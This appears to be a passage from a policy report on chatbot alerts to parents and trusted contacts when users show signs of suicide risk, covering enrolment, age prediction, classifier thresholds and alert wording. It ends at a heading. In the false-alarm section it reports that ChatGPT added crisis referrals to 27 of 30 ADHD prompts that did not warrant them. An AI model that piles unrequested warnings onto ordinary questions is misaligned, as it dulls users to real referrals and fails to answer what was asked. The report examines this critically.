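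Regular summaries would let parents notice possible problems themselves, even if the software had flagged nothing. For example, a report that a 14-year-old spent four hours a night with one chatbot character could start a useful conversation. Instagram now shows supervising parents the general topics that shape a teenager's recommendations, according to Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026). Listing chatbot topics would be riskier than revealing an interest in basketball videos, because the list could show that a teenager had discussed sexuality or abuse before they were ready to tell their parents. A summary limited to how long and how often the teenager used the chatbot would avoid this, but it would also miss a short conversation about suicide.

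None of the services in the table gives parents full transcripts. Transcripts would let parents catch what software missed and judge whether an alert was a mistake. But a teenager who knows a parent can read everything has a strong reason to use another account or chatbot, or to say nothing, and then neither the parent nor the provider would learn about the danger. A teenager in Adam Raine's position might have been safer if his parents had read his conversations, but he might never have had them on an account his parents could read.

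Alerts combined with a plain report of time spent seem the best compromise. Larry Magid, who heads the online safety group ConnectSafely, argued similarly in Meta's announcement that teenagers have a right to privacy, but parents need to know if a child may be at risk of self-harm.

### Who can end the link

A teenager has to accept ChatGPT's link to a parent's account and can remove it at any time. This makes the link easier for a parent to propose and for a teenager to accept. But a teenager planning to hurt themselves can unlink first and stop the alerts. OpenAI partly addresses this by telling the parent about the unlinking, which is itself a sign that something has changed.

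If only the parent could end the link, the alerts would stay on, but a controlling or violent parent would also keep receiving them. That is a strong reason to give the teenager some way to unlink. Alerts could continue for a day or two after the teenager unlinked, so that a sudden decision during a crisis would not stop them immediately. But a teenager who feared the parent would need to end the link at once, and a provider would struggle to tell which situation the teenager was in.

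ChatGPT makes this choice harder by tying the alerts to the parent's control over settings. A 16-year-old might be content for a parent to hear about a suicidal crisis but resent a block on late-night use. The teenager can remove the block only by unlinking, which also ends the alerts. OpenAI could offer teenagers an alerts-only link, much as it offers adults a trusted contact. More teenagers would probably accept that kind of link, and fewer would have a reason to unlink.

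### The same rules at 13 and at 17

ChatGPT applies the same linking rules to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. The institute also compared how ChatGPT treated accounts registered at those ages and found no meaningful difference in language, complexity or topics.

Other companies apply different rules at different ages within the teenage years. On Instagram, teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the default protections, according to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts*. Google lets children choose to end supervision at 13, the minimum age for using ChatGPT.

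There is a good case for giving parents more control at 13 than at 17. A 13-year-old usually lives at home, has little practice finding help alone, and depends on a parent to arrange care. A 17-year-old may have a job, a car and their own doctor, and will lose the alerts within a year anyway. A provider could require a parent's agreement before a user under 16 ends the alerts, and let older teenagers unlink their accounts freely. For suicidal danger, though, the alert should probably work the same way at both ages. A 17-year-old has a stronger claim to privacy about everyday matters, but a parent can do as much to keep them alive as they could for a 13-year-old.

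Any rule of this kind needs an accurate age, and ChatGPT takes the user's word for it at sign-up.

### How many families enrol

The best public figures on account linking come from social networks, where very few teenagers' accounts are linked to a parent's. The NBC News article *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools* reported written answers that the companies gave the US Senate in March 2024. Snapchat had about 60 million daily users under 18 worldwide, and parents had linked to 400,000 teenagers' accounts, or roughly 0.7%. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, had 15,500 linked children's accounts. It had about 2.7 million monthly users under 18 in the United States alone, so the share was at most 0.6%, and lower if some of the linked accounts were in other countries.

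Instagram probably does better, but Meta has not given a clear figure. By the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had supervision turned on, according to anonymous sources in The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them*, as quoted by Social Media Today. In May 2026, Meta announced that the number of American teenagers under supervision had more than doubled in a year, but it did not give the starting number, so the share under supervision remains unclear. When lawyers for a group of US states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, in August, he could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the percentage, according to eNCA's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026).

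The same trial showed how a company can make a little-used feature look popular. In 2021, Meta announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set up Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling, kept it on. According to internal documents, 1.8% of accounts used it. Both figures can be true, because the first covers only teenagers who had already turned the feature on. Any future claim about linked parents should include the share of all teenagers' accounts that are linked to a parent.

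There is still no such figure for chatbots. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney, who works on AI at Common Sense Media, and Jenny Radesky noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the number of linked families as of August 2026. Torney had called the original controls "a good starting point" in OpenAI's launch post, but by August he and Radesky were warning that parental controls fail most families, who don't understand or adopt them. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the main findings covered time spent, break reminders and study tools, but not the share of teenagers with a linked parent.

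If ChatGPT families linked accounts at Snapchat's rate, OpenAI would have a parent to alert for about seven of every 1,000 teenagers in crisis. If 10% of families linked accounts, it would have one for 100 of every 1,000. Both figures may be too high, because teenagers who hide their distress or don't get on with their parents may be less likely to have a linked account. Many teenagers could be affected, since 12% of American teenagers surveyed for *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) said they had got emotional support from chatbots.

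In a survey by Ipsos (2023), 60% of parents who didn't use such tools said they trusted their children to make good decisions, and 29% didn't know about the tools. Better advertising would address only the lack of awareness. A provider might persuade more of these parents by presenting the alert separately from the controls, since a parent can trust a teenager's judgment and still want to know if the teenager is suicidal.

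When a company can apply a setting by itself, turning it on by default works much better than inviting people to opt in. Meta reports that 97% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 have stayed within its automatic restrictions, though this is partly because they need a parent's permission to loosen them. A provider can't turn on parental alerts by default because it doesn't know who the parent is. It can only ask for a parent's details at sign-up or require them to open the account.

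The institute recommends that OpenAI either require a link or find a way to help teenagers whose parents haven't set one up. OpenAI's terms already require parental permission for users under 18, but the company does not verify it at sign-up, so it could ask for the link then. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, objects to relying on parents at all. He told Ortutay that Meta was shifting the burden to parents, and that children deserve protection whether or not a parent has enrolled.

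He is right about protections that need no second person, such as a safer reply or a crisis referral. But someone has to receive an alert, and for most 14-year-olds a parent is the obvious choice. A compulsory link would reach far more families than an optional one, but it would also shut out teenagers whose parents are absent, hostile or unable to use the system, and reward those who lied about their age. A better first step would be to ask every teenager to invite a parent at sign-up, let them decline, and ask again later. A teenager who declined could name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. ChatGPT doesn't currently offer this to minors as a separate option.

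### What the law requires

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. As enacted, the law does not require operators to alert a parent.

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed further laws on children's use of chatbots and social media. They include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*) and penalties for technology companies over harm to children (Education Week, 2026, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*). The institute adds that the new rules will require OpenAI to turn off personalised advertising and similar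 settings for Californian teenagers, who should not be able to turn them back on alone even if they unlink from a parent. Protection for those settings will no longer depend on whether the family has enrolled.

The CHAT Act, a US Senate bill, went much further as introduced in September 2025. It would let minors use companion chatbots only with a parent's verified consent and through an account linked to the parent's. Providers would also have to tell the parent immediately about any interaction involving suicidal ideation. Mandatory linking would close most of the enrolment gap for teenagers who give their real age, and they could no longer end the link themselves. But telling parents immediately would leave little time for human review, and the requirement could cover a homework question about a suicide in a novel. The alerts that OpenAI and Meta now send are narrower in both respects.

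Court settlements may also shape these tools. AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control* describes a proposed settlement of up to $18 billion under which Meta would limit under-18s to a combined two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, and a parent would have to approve any change to the default time limits and overnight blocks. The terms apply to social media, not chatbots, but they follow the model in which the parent rather than the teenager controls the setting.

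### Teenagers with adult accounts

These rules apply only to users whom the provider recognises as minors. A 13-year-old who enters a false birth date gets an adult account, and the parent may never learn that it exists. OpenAI addresses this with age prediction, software that estimates a user's age from signals such as the topics they discuss, when they are active and how long the account has existed. When it announced the plan in 2025, the company promised to apply teenage settings whenever it was unsure of a user's age.

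The institute tested this on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents entered about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, both during and after school hours. They talked about puberty, middle-school homework, locker combinations, summer camps and needing a parent to drive them places. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT never moved any of the accounts into the teenage experience or asked for proof of age.

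In some replies ChatGPT correctly gave the user's age as 13, yet the account kept its adult settings. Evidently, the age the chatbot gives in its replies doesn't change how the software classifies the account. The institute worries that a parent who sees ChatGPT address a child as a child will assume the protections are on.

The test does not show what share of real teenagers OpenAI misclassifies. The accounts were few and all based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a week may be too short for software that draws on longer patterns of use. A teenager who has been asking school questions for a year might be easier to identify. OpenAI told Reuters that the institute's testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work, but the explanation in Geo News' report concerned the delay after linking accounts, not age prediction. Still, a user's statement that they are 13 is about as clear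 a signal as the software could receive, and it could at least prompt a request to confirm the user's age.

Other companies are trying to estimate users' ages. Google said in *New digital protections for kids, teens and parents* that it would test a model in the United States that judges whether a user is over or under 18. Manifest Media reported that Meta analyses photos and videos for signs of age such as height and bone structure. A chatbot that receives mostly text has less evidence of age to analyse.

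OpenAI can also make the opposite mistake and decide that a linked 16-year-old is an adult, which ends the link and stops the alerts. OpenAI tells the parent, but the teenager has to verify their age or accept a new invitation. A teenager who liked the extra freedom could choose to do neither. Requiring the parent's confirmation before ending an existing link would prevent this, though it would briefly delay the change for people who really had turned 18.

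## Detecting a crisis and deciding when to alert

A trusted contact or linked parent can only help if the provider notices the crisis. Few conversations with a general-purpose chatbot involve a crisis, so even accurate software can flag more people who are safe than people who are in danger.

### From a message to an alert

The software is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories. It gives text a higher risk score the more closely the text resembles known examples of a crisis. If the score passes a threshold the provider has chosen, the software flags the conversation. A reviewer then reads the conversation and decides whether to send a safety notification.

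A classifier can score single messages, whole conversations or months of history. Scoring single messages is quick and takes little computation, but a song lyric and a statement of intent can look identical. The whole conversation usually shows which one the message was, and it can reveal a danger that builds up even when no single message is alarming. A long history can show that someone is getting worse, but the provider has to keep and analyse much more private material.

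OpenAI's public descriptions don't make clear which of these its alerts rely on. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, but it is about harmful material in general. The help page on parental controls says that safety notifications "are not real-time monitoring". Both can be true if the software flags a conversation immediately and the review takes longer.

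OpenAI is more open about its human review. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, said in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that full-time employees review everything the software flags before OpenAI notifies a parent. Jonas said the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt. For Trusted Contact, the one-hour target covers only the review. When asked which conversations about eating disorders would trigger an alert, OpenAI said only that any sign of possible "serious self-harm" could.

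Outsiders still lack the figures needed to judge the system, including how many crises the software misses and what share of flags the reviewers pass on. Josh Golin of Fairplay asked for the number of chats flagged each day, the number of reviewers and the average time they spend on each chat. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media asked whether anyone should trust the classifiers that choose what the reviewers see. The classifiers' reliability is the more basic problem, because reviewers can correct a false flag but never see a conversation that the classifiers missed.

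OpenAI has begun to publish tests of how its models handle sensitive conversations with under-18s, including about self-harm and eating disorders. But these tests don't measure how reliably the alert system detects a crisis. ChatGPT could answer a suicidal teenager well while the alert system failed to flag the conversation.

### Research on detection

Most existing data for research on detecting suicide risk consists of isolated posts from public social networks, according to *SuiChat-CN* (2026), which built a test set from Chinese group chats. In a chatbot conversation, a classifier trained on such posts may recognise an explicit statement but miss a remark whose meaning depends on earlier messages.

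Other researchers simulate the user. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) examines an open-source safety test called VERA-MH. Language models played ten characters whose suicide risk was none, low, high or immediate. Some disclosed it openly and others only vaguely. The characters held 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots, and a psychologist and two counsellors rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was involved. Researchers using this method know each character's risk level in advance and can deliberately test vague disclosures, but a language model may not write like a person in distress.

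*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. Ash has a safety classifier that runs separately from the model that writes its replies. To find what the classifier missed, the researchers had another language model judge each conversation four times. Clinicians then read the conversations that only this model had flagged, and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80.

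Ash's replies gave crisis resources in 77 of those 80 conversations, so the misses had little effect on crisis referral. But if Ash had relied on the classifier to alert a friend, it would not have sent an alert in any of the 80. The classifier caught 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged, but the clinicians did not check those 456. Even if all of them were real cases, the classifier would have found only 85% of the real cases in this group.

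The researchers also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the software's verdict. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Three measures describe this result:

- Sensitivity, the share of real crises that the software flags, was 100%. With only six cases, though, the true figure could be as low as 54%.
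- Specificity, the share of conversations without a crisis that the software leaves unflagged, was 99.2%.
- Precision, the share of flags that concern a real crisis, was 55%.

Precision depends on how common crises are. In this sample, 1% of conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which is not surprising for a mental health app. If only 0.15% did, software with the same error rates would have a precision of about 15%.

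Some users' messages are also hard for any software to understand. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages. In another conversation, the user referred to self-harm only at the end, with an ambiguous abbreviation.

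A chatbot can reduce this kind of ambiguity by asking what the user means, which also gives a reviewer more information. ChatGPT seems to have started doing this less with teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that nearly all of its replies to prompts that warranted a crisis referral contained a question before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, compared with 13% afterwards.

### A worked example

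Suppose 1,000,000 users have an active contact and 1,500 of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which is the rate OpenAI has published for all its users. The error rates below are assumptions, and for simplicity each user's week counts as one conversation.

Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. It flags 1,200 of the 1,500 users in crisis and misses 300. It also flags 0.5% of the other 998,500 users, or about 4,990 people. Only 1,200 of the roughly 6,190 flags are correct, a precision of 19%.

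If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing the flags takes about 1,030 hours a week, or 26 full-time staff. Suppose the reviewers pass on 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. About 1,330 alerts then go out, of which 1,080 are correct and 250 are false alarms. Human review therefore raises precision from 19% to 81%, but it also stops 120 correct flags. The software had already missed 300 people, so 420 of the 1,500 people in crisis have a contact who is not alerted.

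The example makes staffing look easier than it is. About 37 flags arrive in an average hour, enough to keep six reviewers busy around the clock. The provider would need more reviewers at busy times, or some reviews would miss the one-hour target. It would also need more if the software judged each conversation separately. If each user had ten conversations a week and specificity stayed at 99.5%, there would be about 50,000 false flags a week, and reviewing all the flags would take more than 200 full-time staff.

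OpenAI describes its reviewers as "a small team", which may be enough while few users have enrolled. On the assumptions above, 100 million enrolled users would require 2,600 reviewers. Low enrolment keeps the review affordable but is bad for users in crisis.

### Moving the threshold

If a provider lowers the threshold, the software catches more crises but also raises more false flags. A higher threshold reduces both. The table keeps the same million users and reviewers and changes only the software's error rates, which are again assumptions.

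| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 98% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| True flags | 1,425 | 1,200 | 750 |
| False flags | 19,970 | 4,990 | 1,000 |
| Precision of flags | 7% | 19% | 43% |
| Full-time reviewers | 89 | 26 | 7 |
| Alerts sent | 2,280 | 1,330 | 725 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 56% | 81% | 93% |
| People in crisis with no alert | 218 | 420 | 825 |

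Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 405 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, which seems worthwhile if a missed crisis is worse than a false alarm. Lowering it again, from middle to low, adds about 200 correct alerts and 750 false ones, and reviewers have to read about 75 more conversations for each additional correct alert. Each lower threshold admits weaker evidence, so reaching each additional person takes more review and produces more false alerts.

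The low column probably also overstates how accurate the reviewers would be. With a precision of 7%, they would read about 14 harmless conversations for every real crisis. Tired reviewers who expect false alarms may miss a real crisis, and others may escalate too many conversations for fear of missing one.

### Talking about suicide and attempting it

An alert counts as "correct" in this example if the person has explicitly discussed suicidal plans or intent, whether or not they would have gone on to make an attempt. In the US government's 2023 household survey on drug use and health, 12.8 million adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year and 1.5 million reported an attempt. Most people who seriously consider suicide in a given year do not attempt it that year, and far fewer die by suicide than attempt it.

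Clinicians and researchers have tried for decades to predict who will attempt or die by suicide. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies and found that known risk factors predicted later attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. Statistical models that combine many factors do better, but they still produce many false alarms because suicide is rare. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) found that, for most models, at most 1% of the people marked as high-risk went on to die by suicide.

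Chatbot conversations may be better evidence than a medical record because they can show what someone is thinking at the time. Providers have not published evidence that these conversations predict suicide attempts, and such evidence would be hard to collect because a provider rarely learns what happened after the chat. If 1% of the 1,080 people correctly identified in the example would have attempted suicide within a week, the alerts would have covered about 11 people who were going to make an attempt in that time.

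Alerts that aren't followed by an attempt would still be useful, because someone with a suicidal plan needs help either way. But a provider that reports 81% precision should say that its software and staff recognise suicidal conversations, not that they predict who will make an attempt. A contact who finds the person alive and calm can't conclude that the alert was a mistake.

### Common Sense Media's notification tests

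In 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran two tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts. One measured how little conversation would trigger an alert. The testers created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and no chat history, and linked each to a parent's account before starting any conversations. They played four teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. Some conversations lasted less than five minutes, others lasted 15, 30 or 45 minutes, and two lasted an hour. All included explicit disclosures, but no account produced an alert, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or later.

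The other evidence came from the institute's longer tests of how ChatGPT handles mental health. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from one account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent's account. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. The parent's account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure.

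After the launch, testers used a different 13-year-old's account to send 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource. Again two alerts arrived, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, but each came within an hour of testing on its topic. Neither gave the time of the conversation, and no further alerts arrived on either topic, although the testers kept discussing both.

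The second pair was much faster than the first. It was also faster than in November 2025, when Engadget reported that Common Sense Media had waited between 24 and more than 48 hours for alerts and sometimes received none. OpenAI may have improved its review, but two accounts are too few to be sure. The second pair does show that the company can meet its target at least some of the time.

OpenAI's main objection concerned the new accounts. It told the institute that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and it later updated a help page to reflect this. In Geo News' report, a spokesperson said that most of the testing may have finished before the alerts became active. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the company said it uses the time to check the parent's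 identity so that it doesn't connect a teenager to the wrong adult. The delay applies once, when the accounts are linked, not to each alert.

This is a sensible reason for a delay, but it can't account for all the results. The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Its article, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), reports that testers also saw failures "well beyond that window". The institute has not said how many accounts were in each group, which is the figure readers most need. If eight had been linked long enough, for example, eight misses in a row would still be compatible with a sensitivity of up to about 31%.

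OpenAI could also show parents when the alerts start working, since even experienced testers did not know about the delay.

The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a disclosure is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then disclosed a crisis for the first time might get no more protection than the new accounts did. That is possible, but the two tests differed in other ways. The new accounts were on the free version, while the accounts that produced alerts appear to have been paid. The longer tests gave the software hundreds more chances to flag something. Eating-disorder alerts went live on 10 September, so earlier conversations about eating disorders could not have produced one.

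Outsiders also can't tell whether the software failed to flag the new accounts or flagged them and the reviewers decided against an alert, perhaps because the conversations looked like tests. A better experiment would make the same disclosure on new accounts, accounts with months of homework questions and accounts with a history of sensitive topics, with all of them on the same version and linked for at least a day.

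Some coverage led with the number of alerts per prompt, which was two for 251 serious prompts, or less than 1%. This rate is a poor measure of sensitivity for three reasons. First, the prompts came from one account, so they resemble one teenager in a long crisis more than 251 teenagers, and a parent needs to hear about that crisis soon but doesn't need an alert for every prompt. Second, the psychiatrists were judging whether a prompt warranted a crisis resource, which is a lower bar than alerting a parent. Third, the prompts covered many conditions, including psychosis and substance use, for which OpenAI has not announced alerts.

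A fair measure would be the share of separate crises that led to an alert within an hour, counting only crises of a kind the alerts cover, on accounts where alerts were active. By that measure, the new accounts are the more worrying result, because none of their crises led to an alert. The missing repeat alerts also matter, because a parent who checked on their child on Monday would want to know if the danger returned on Thursday.

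The institute saw faster alerts when it tested mental health apps made for teenagers, where similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and a larger share of them are likely to be in distress, so the apps can check each flag quickly.

### False alarms in school monitoring

American schools have used this kind of software for years. Gaggle scans what students write in their school accounts, and its staff review flagged material before alerting the school. GoGuardian's Beacon scans what students type and view on school devices for signs of suicide risk. The companies rarely publish false-alarm rates, so most of the evidence on false alarms comes from public records and reporters.

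In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle's software alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms over homework, Sharon Lurye reported for the Associated Press in August 2025, using records it had requested. Students in a photography class had to explain themselves at the principal's office after the software wrongly detected nudity in their pictures. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

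These alerts covered more than self-harm, so their error rate doesn't measure precision for suicide risk. But it does suggest that the worked example assumes reviewers are more accurate than they really are. If two-thirds of the alerts were still wrong after human review, 1,080 correct alerts would come with about 2,000 false ones instead of 250.

Responses to the alerts varied widely. Lurye reported that Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 of the cases ended in involuntary hospitalisation. Some of those students may have needed urgent care, but the count doesn't show how many did. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after her school's software flagged an offensive joke she had made in an online chat.

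In December 2024, Ellen Barry reported in The New York Times on a Beacon alert that helped a student and another that was a false alarm. One night in Neosho, Missouri, a school counsellor received an alert and passed it to the police. They woke the mother of a 16-year-old girl who had already begun a suicide attempt, and got the girl to hospital. In the other case, the police woke a 17-year-old over a poem she had written years earlier. Software can easily make that mistake if it scores text without checking when the student wrote it.

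School staff can usually open a flagged document and close the case if it turns out to be, for example, an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. A parent or friend who receives a chatbot provider's safety notification without a transcript can't check it this way, so the provider has to catch false alarms before it sends anything.

### How certain a provider should be

The threshold for alerting depends on how much worse it is to miss a crisis than to raise a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer puts the probability of a real crisis at *p*, missing a crisis would do harm *M*, and a false alarm would do harm *F*. The expected harm of staying silent is *p* × *M*, and the expected harm of sending an alert is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Alerting does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed crisis is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should send the alert whenever the probability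 is above 10%.

The main argument for alerting on ambiguous signs is that a death can't be undone, while most false alarms end in an awkward conversation. People in danger also often hint at their plans rather than state them, or use a code as the Ash user did, so a rule that requires an explicit statement will miss some of those who hide their distress best. Meta follows this reasoning when it alerts parents even if a teenager's intent is unclear.

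However, *M* is only the harm that an alert would have prevented. If the contact doesn't see the alert until morning, or doesn't know what to do, *M* is smaller and the reviewer should be more certain before sending one. *F* can also be larger than it looks. A false alarm may lead to a police visit or a hospital stay. It may also reveal a young person's sexuality to their parents, as happened to some students whose schools used monitoring software.

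False alarms also do harm that builds up. Users may confide less, and a parent who has had three false alarms may ignore the fourth alert. The Youth AI Safety Institute similarly warned that teenagers who see too many crisis referrals may stop reading them. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which warranted one.

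A low threshold also intrudes on people whose contacts are never alerted, because staff read their conversations. In the worked example, staff read the private conversations of about 4,990 people a week who had shown no explicit sign of planning suicide, and the low threshold would raise that number to nearly 20,000. When OpenAI extended parental alerts to violence in July 2026, it made a similar case for restraint. An update to its *자녀 보호 기능 소개* (2025), the Korean page about its parental controls, says the added alerts are "designed to be narrow" and are not meant for fiction, gaming, general anger or abstract questions.

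Eating disorders need a different kind of threshold because the signs are common. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget about a 2023 analysis in which 22% of children and adolescents screened positive for disordered eating. Even perfectly accurate software would alert the parents of more than one teenager in five if it flagged all of these cases. OpenAI therefore has to decide how severe a case must be to warrant an alert, as well as how sure it must be that the case is real. Fitzsimmons-Craft supports the alerts because fewer than 20% of people with an eating disorder report ever being treated for it, and one of the most effective treatments for adolescents involves the family.

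The provider could ease much of the disagreement by using two thresholds. The software can send a conversation to a reviewer on fairly weak evidence, as long as there are enough staff to read it properly, and the reviewer can require stronger evidence before alerting anyone. The second threshold could vary with the recipient, since a mistaken message to a chosen friend does less harm than a mistaken call to the police. If a conversation is ambiguous, the chatbot could ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, and the reviewer could wait a few minutes for the answer unless the danger seemed immediate.

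Deciding when to alert depends on reviewers who understand what they are reading. Torney pointed out that American teenagers talk about distress differently from teenagers in the Netherlands or Singapore, and doubted that OpenAI could meet its one-hour target without staff around the world. A reviewer from another country may mistake an obvious joke for a plan, or a real plan for a joke. A provider should therefore measure its error rates separately for each language and age group, because its average could look good even if it missed most of the crises in one group.

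## What to tell the user and the recipient

Once a reviewer decides to send an alert, a friend or parent has to act on a few sentences on a phone. The outcome also depends on two messages the user saw earlier, the explanation at enrolment and the warning that an alert might be sent. A user who understood both is less likely to feel ambushed when the friend or parent calls.

### The explanation at enrolment

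An adult who sets up Trusted Contact ticks a consent box. OpenAI explains the monitoring and human review on its help pages, and also warns users there not to rely on the feature alone, because the contact may not always be available.

The pages don't say how sure reviewers must be before they send an alert or what OpenAI does if the contact never responds. OpenAI also reserves the right to share information related to trusted contacts with the authorities where safety requires it, but a user can't tell from the pages whether naming a friend makes a police visit more or less likely. Many people would want to know that before enrolling.

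OpenAI's suggested wording for asking a friend says a message would mean the user "might be having a hard time", but the alert the friend may later receive says that the user discussed suicide. Although the invitation explains the role, a friend who agreed based on the gentler wording may still be unprepared. The user could add, "It would mean I'd been talking about suicide."

Teenagers seem to get less explanation. The Youth AI Safety Institute lists five pop-ups that appear when a teenager first opens ChatGPT for Teens. The one about wellbeing mentions extra care with sensitive topics and reminders to take a break, but not alerts to parents. A teenager may learn about the alerts when linking accounts, but one who accepts the link to end an argument may not read much. Two sentences would be enough to explain the alerts: "If our staff think you're in serious danger, we'll tell the parent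 you're linked to. They won't see what you wrote."

### The warning before an alert

An adult user receives a warning before staff review the conversation, but OpenAI's pages don't mention a second message telling the user what the reviewers decided. A user who doesn't want to call their contact first could spend the night wondering whether OpenAI will alert that person.

Neither OpenAI's page on parental controls nor Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes a warning to teenagers. Meta AI does encourage a teenager at risk to talk to a parent or another trusted adult.

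A warning lets the user break the news in their own words or correct a mistake, for example by explaining that the alarming lines came from a play. But someone determined to die may hurry, or switch off their phone. *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, a 2025 interview study, reports a similar problem on a British text helpline. Volunteers said that many texters leave when asked for a surname and location in case help needs to be sent. One volunteer guessed that 75% do, but insisted that the number was not data. The prospect of a call from a friend is less frightening than that of an ambulance, but it could also make some users leave.

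During the review, the user knows that a friend may be alerted, but the friend hasn't been told anything yet. ChatGPT should use that time to keep the conversation going and offer a direct connection to a counsellor. If a reviewer has a specific reason to think that warning the user would hasten a suicide attempt, the provider could send the alert first and tell the user immediately afterwards. OpenAI's current sequence doesn't allow this.

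### What current alerts include

OpenAI's sample alert for a trusted contact names the user, says they discussed suicide in a way that "may indicate a serious safety concern", and asks the contact to reach out. It adds that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the person safe and that the system may have misread the conversation. It doesn't include the conversation, when it took place or whether anyone else knows.

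The Youth AI Safety Institute received two similar alerts after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The first reported a prompt that "may be related to suicide or self-harm". This wording is vaguer than the adult version because it could also describe a homework question about *Hamlet*. The second alert concerned behaviours linked to disordered eating.

Meta gives parents who receive an alert expert advice on how to approach the conversation. Parents who use its supervision tools can also see the general topics their teenager discussed with Meta AI over the previous seven days, according to ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026). These topics can give a parent context for an alert, but the teenager loses some privacy even in weeks when nothing is wrong.

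### Five choices in an alert

The alert has to mention suicide. If it reads only "we're worried about Sam", the recipient might think Sam's account was hacked and leave it until morning. But the word "suicide" should not appear in the preview on a locked phone, where a colleague or a younger child might see it.

**Time.** The institute wants OpenAI to include the time of the conversation, which is the easiest improvement to make. In its tests, the delay ranged from under an hour to three days. Suppose a mother reads at 7 a.m. that her son "recently" wrote about suicide. If he wrote it at 6:30, she should go to his room now. If he wrote it on Sunday and has since been to school and football practice, she still needs to talk to him today, but she can choose a good moment. The time reveals little, perhaps only that he was awake late.

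Quoting the user's messages in the alert would let the recipient recognise the words as a song lyric, for example, or judge how desperate the person sounded. But people tell a chatbot things they would never say to the recipient, sometimes about the recipient. A man may have written that he can't face his wife since losing his job. If the alert quotes him, his wife learns about both the job and the suicidal thoughts from a text message, before he can tell her himself. A short extract can also mislead, because the reviewer has to choose which words to include. When it warns the user, the provider could instead invite them to write a sentence for the alert.

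Labeling the user "high risk" in the message would suggest that the provider can predict a suicide attempt, and decades of research give little reason to believe it can. A plain description of what the user talked about is more honest. If the reviewer believes the user is about to act, a text to a friend isn't enough.

**Advice.** The first screen should tell the recipient what to do in the next five minutes. Everything else can go behind a link.

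### A model alert

This version is for an adult's trusted contact in the United States:

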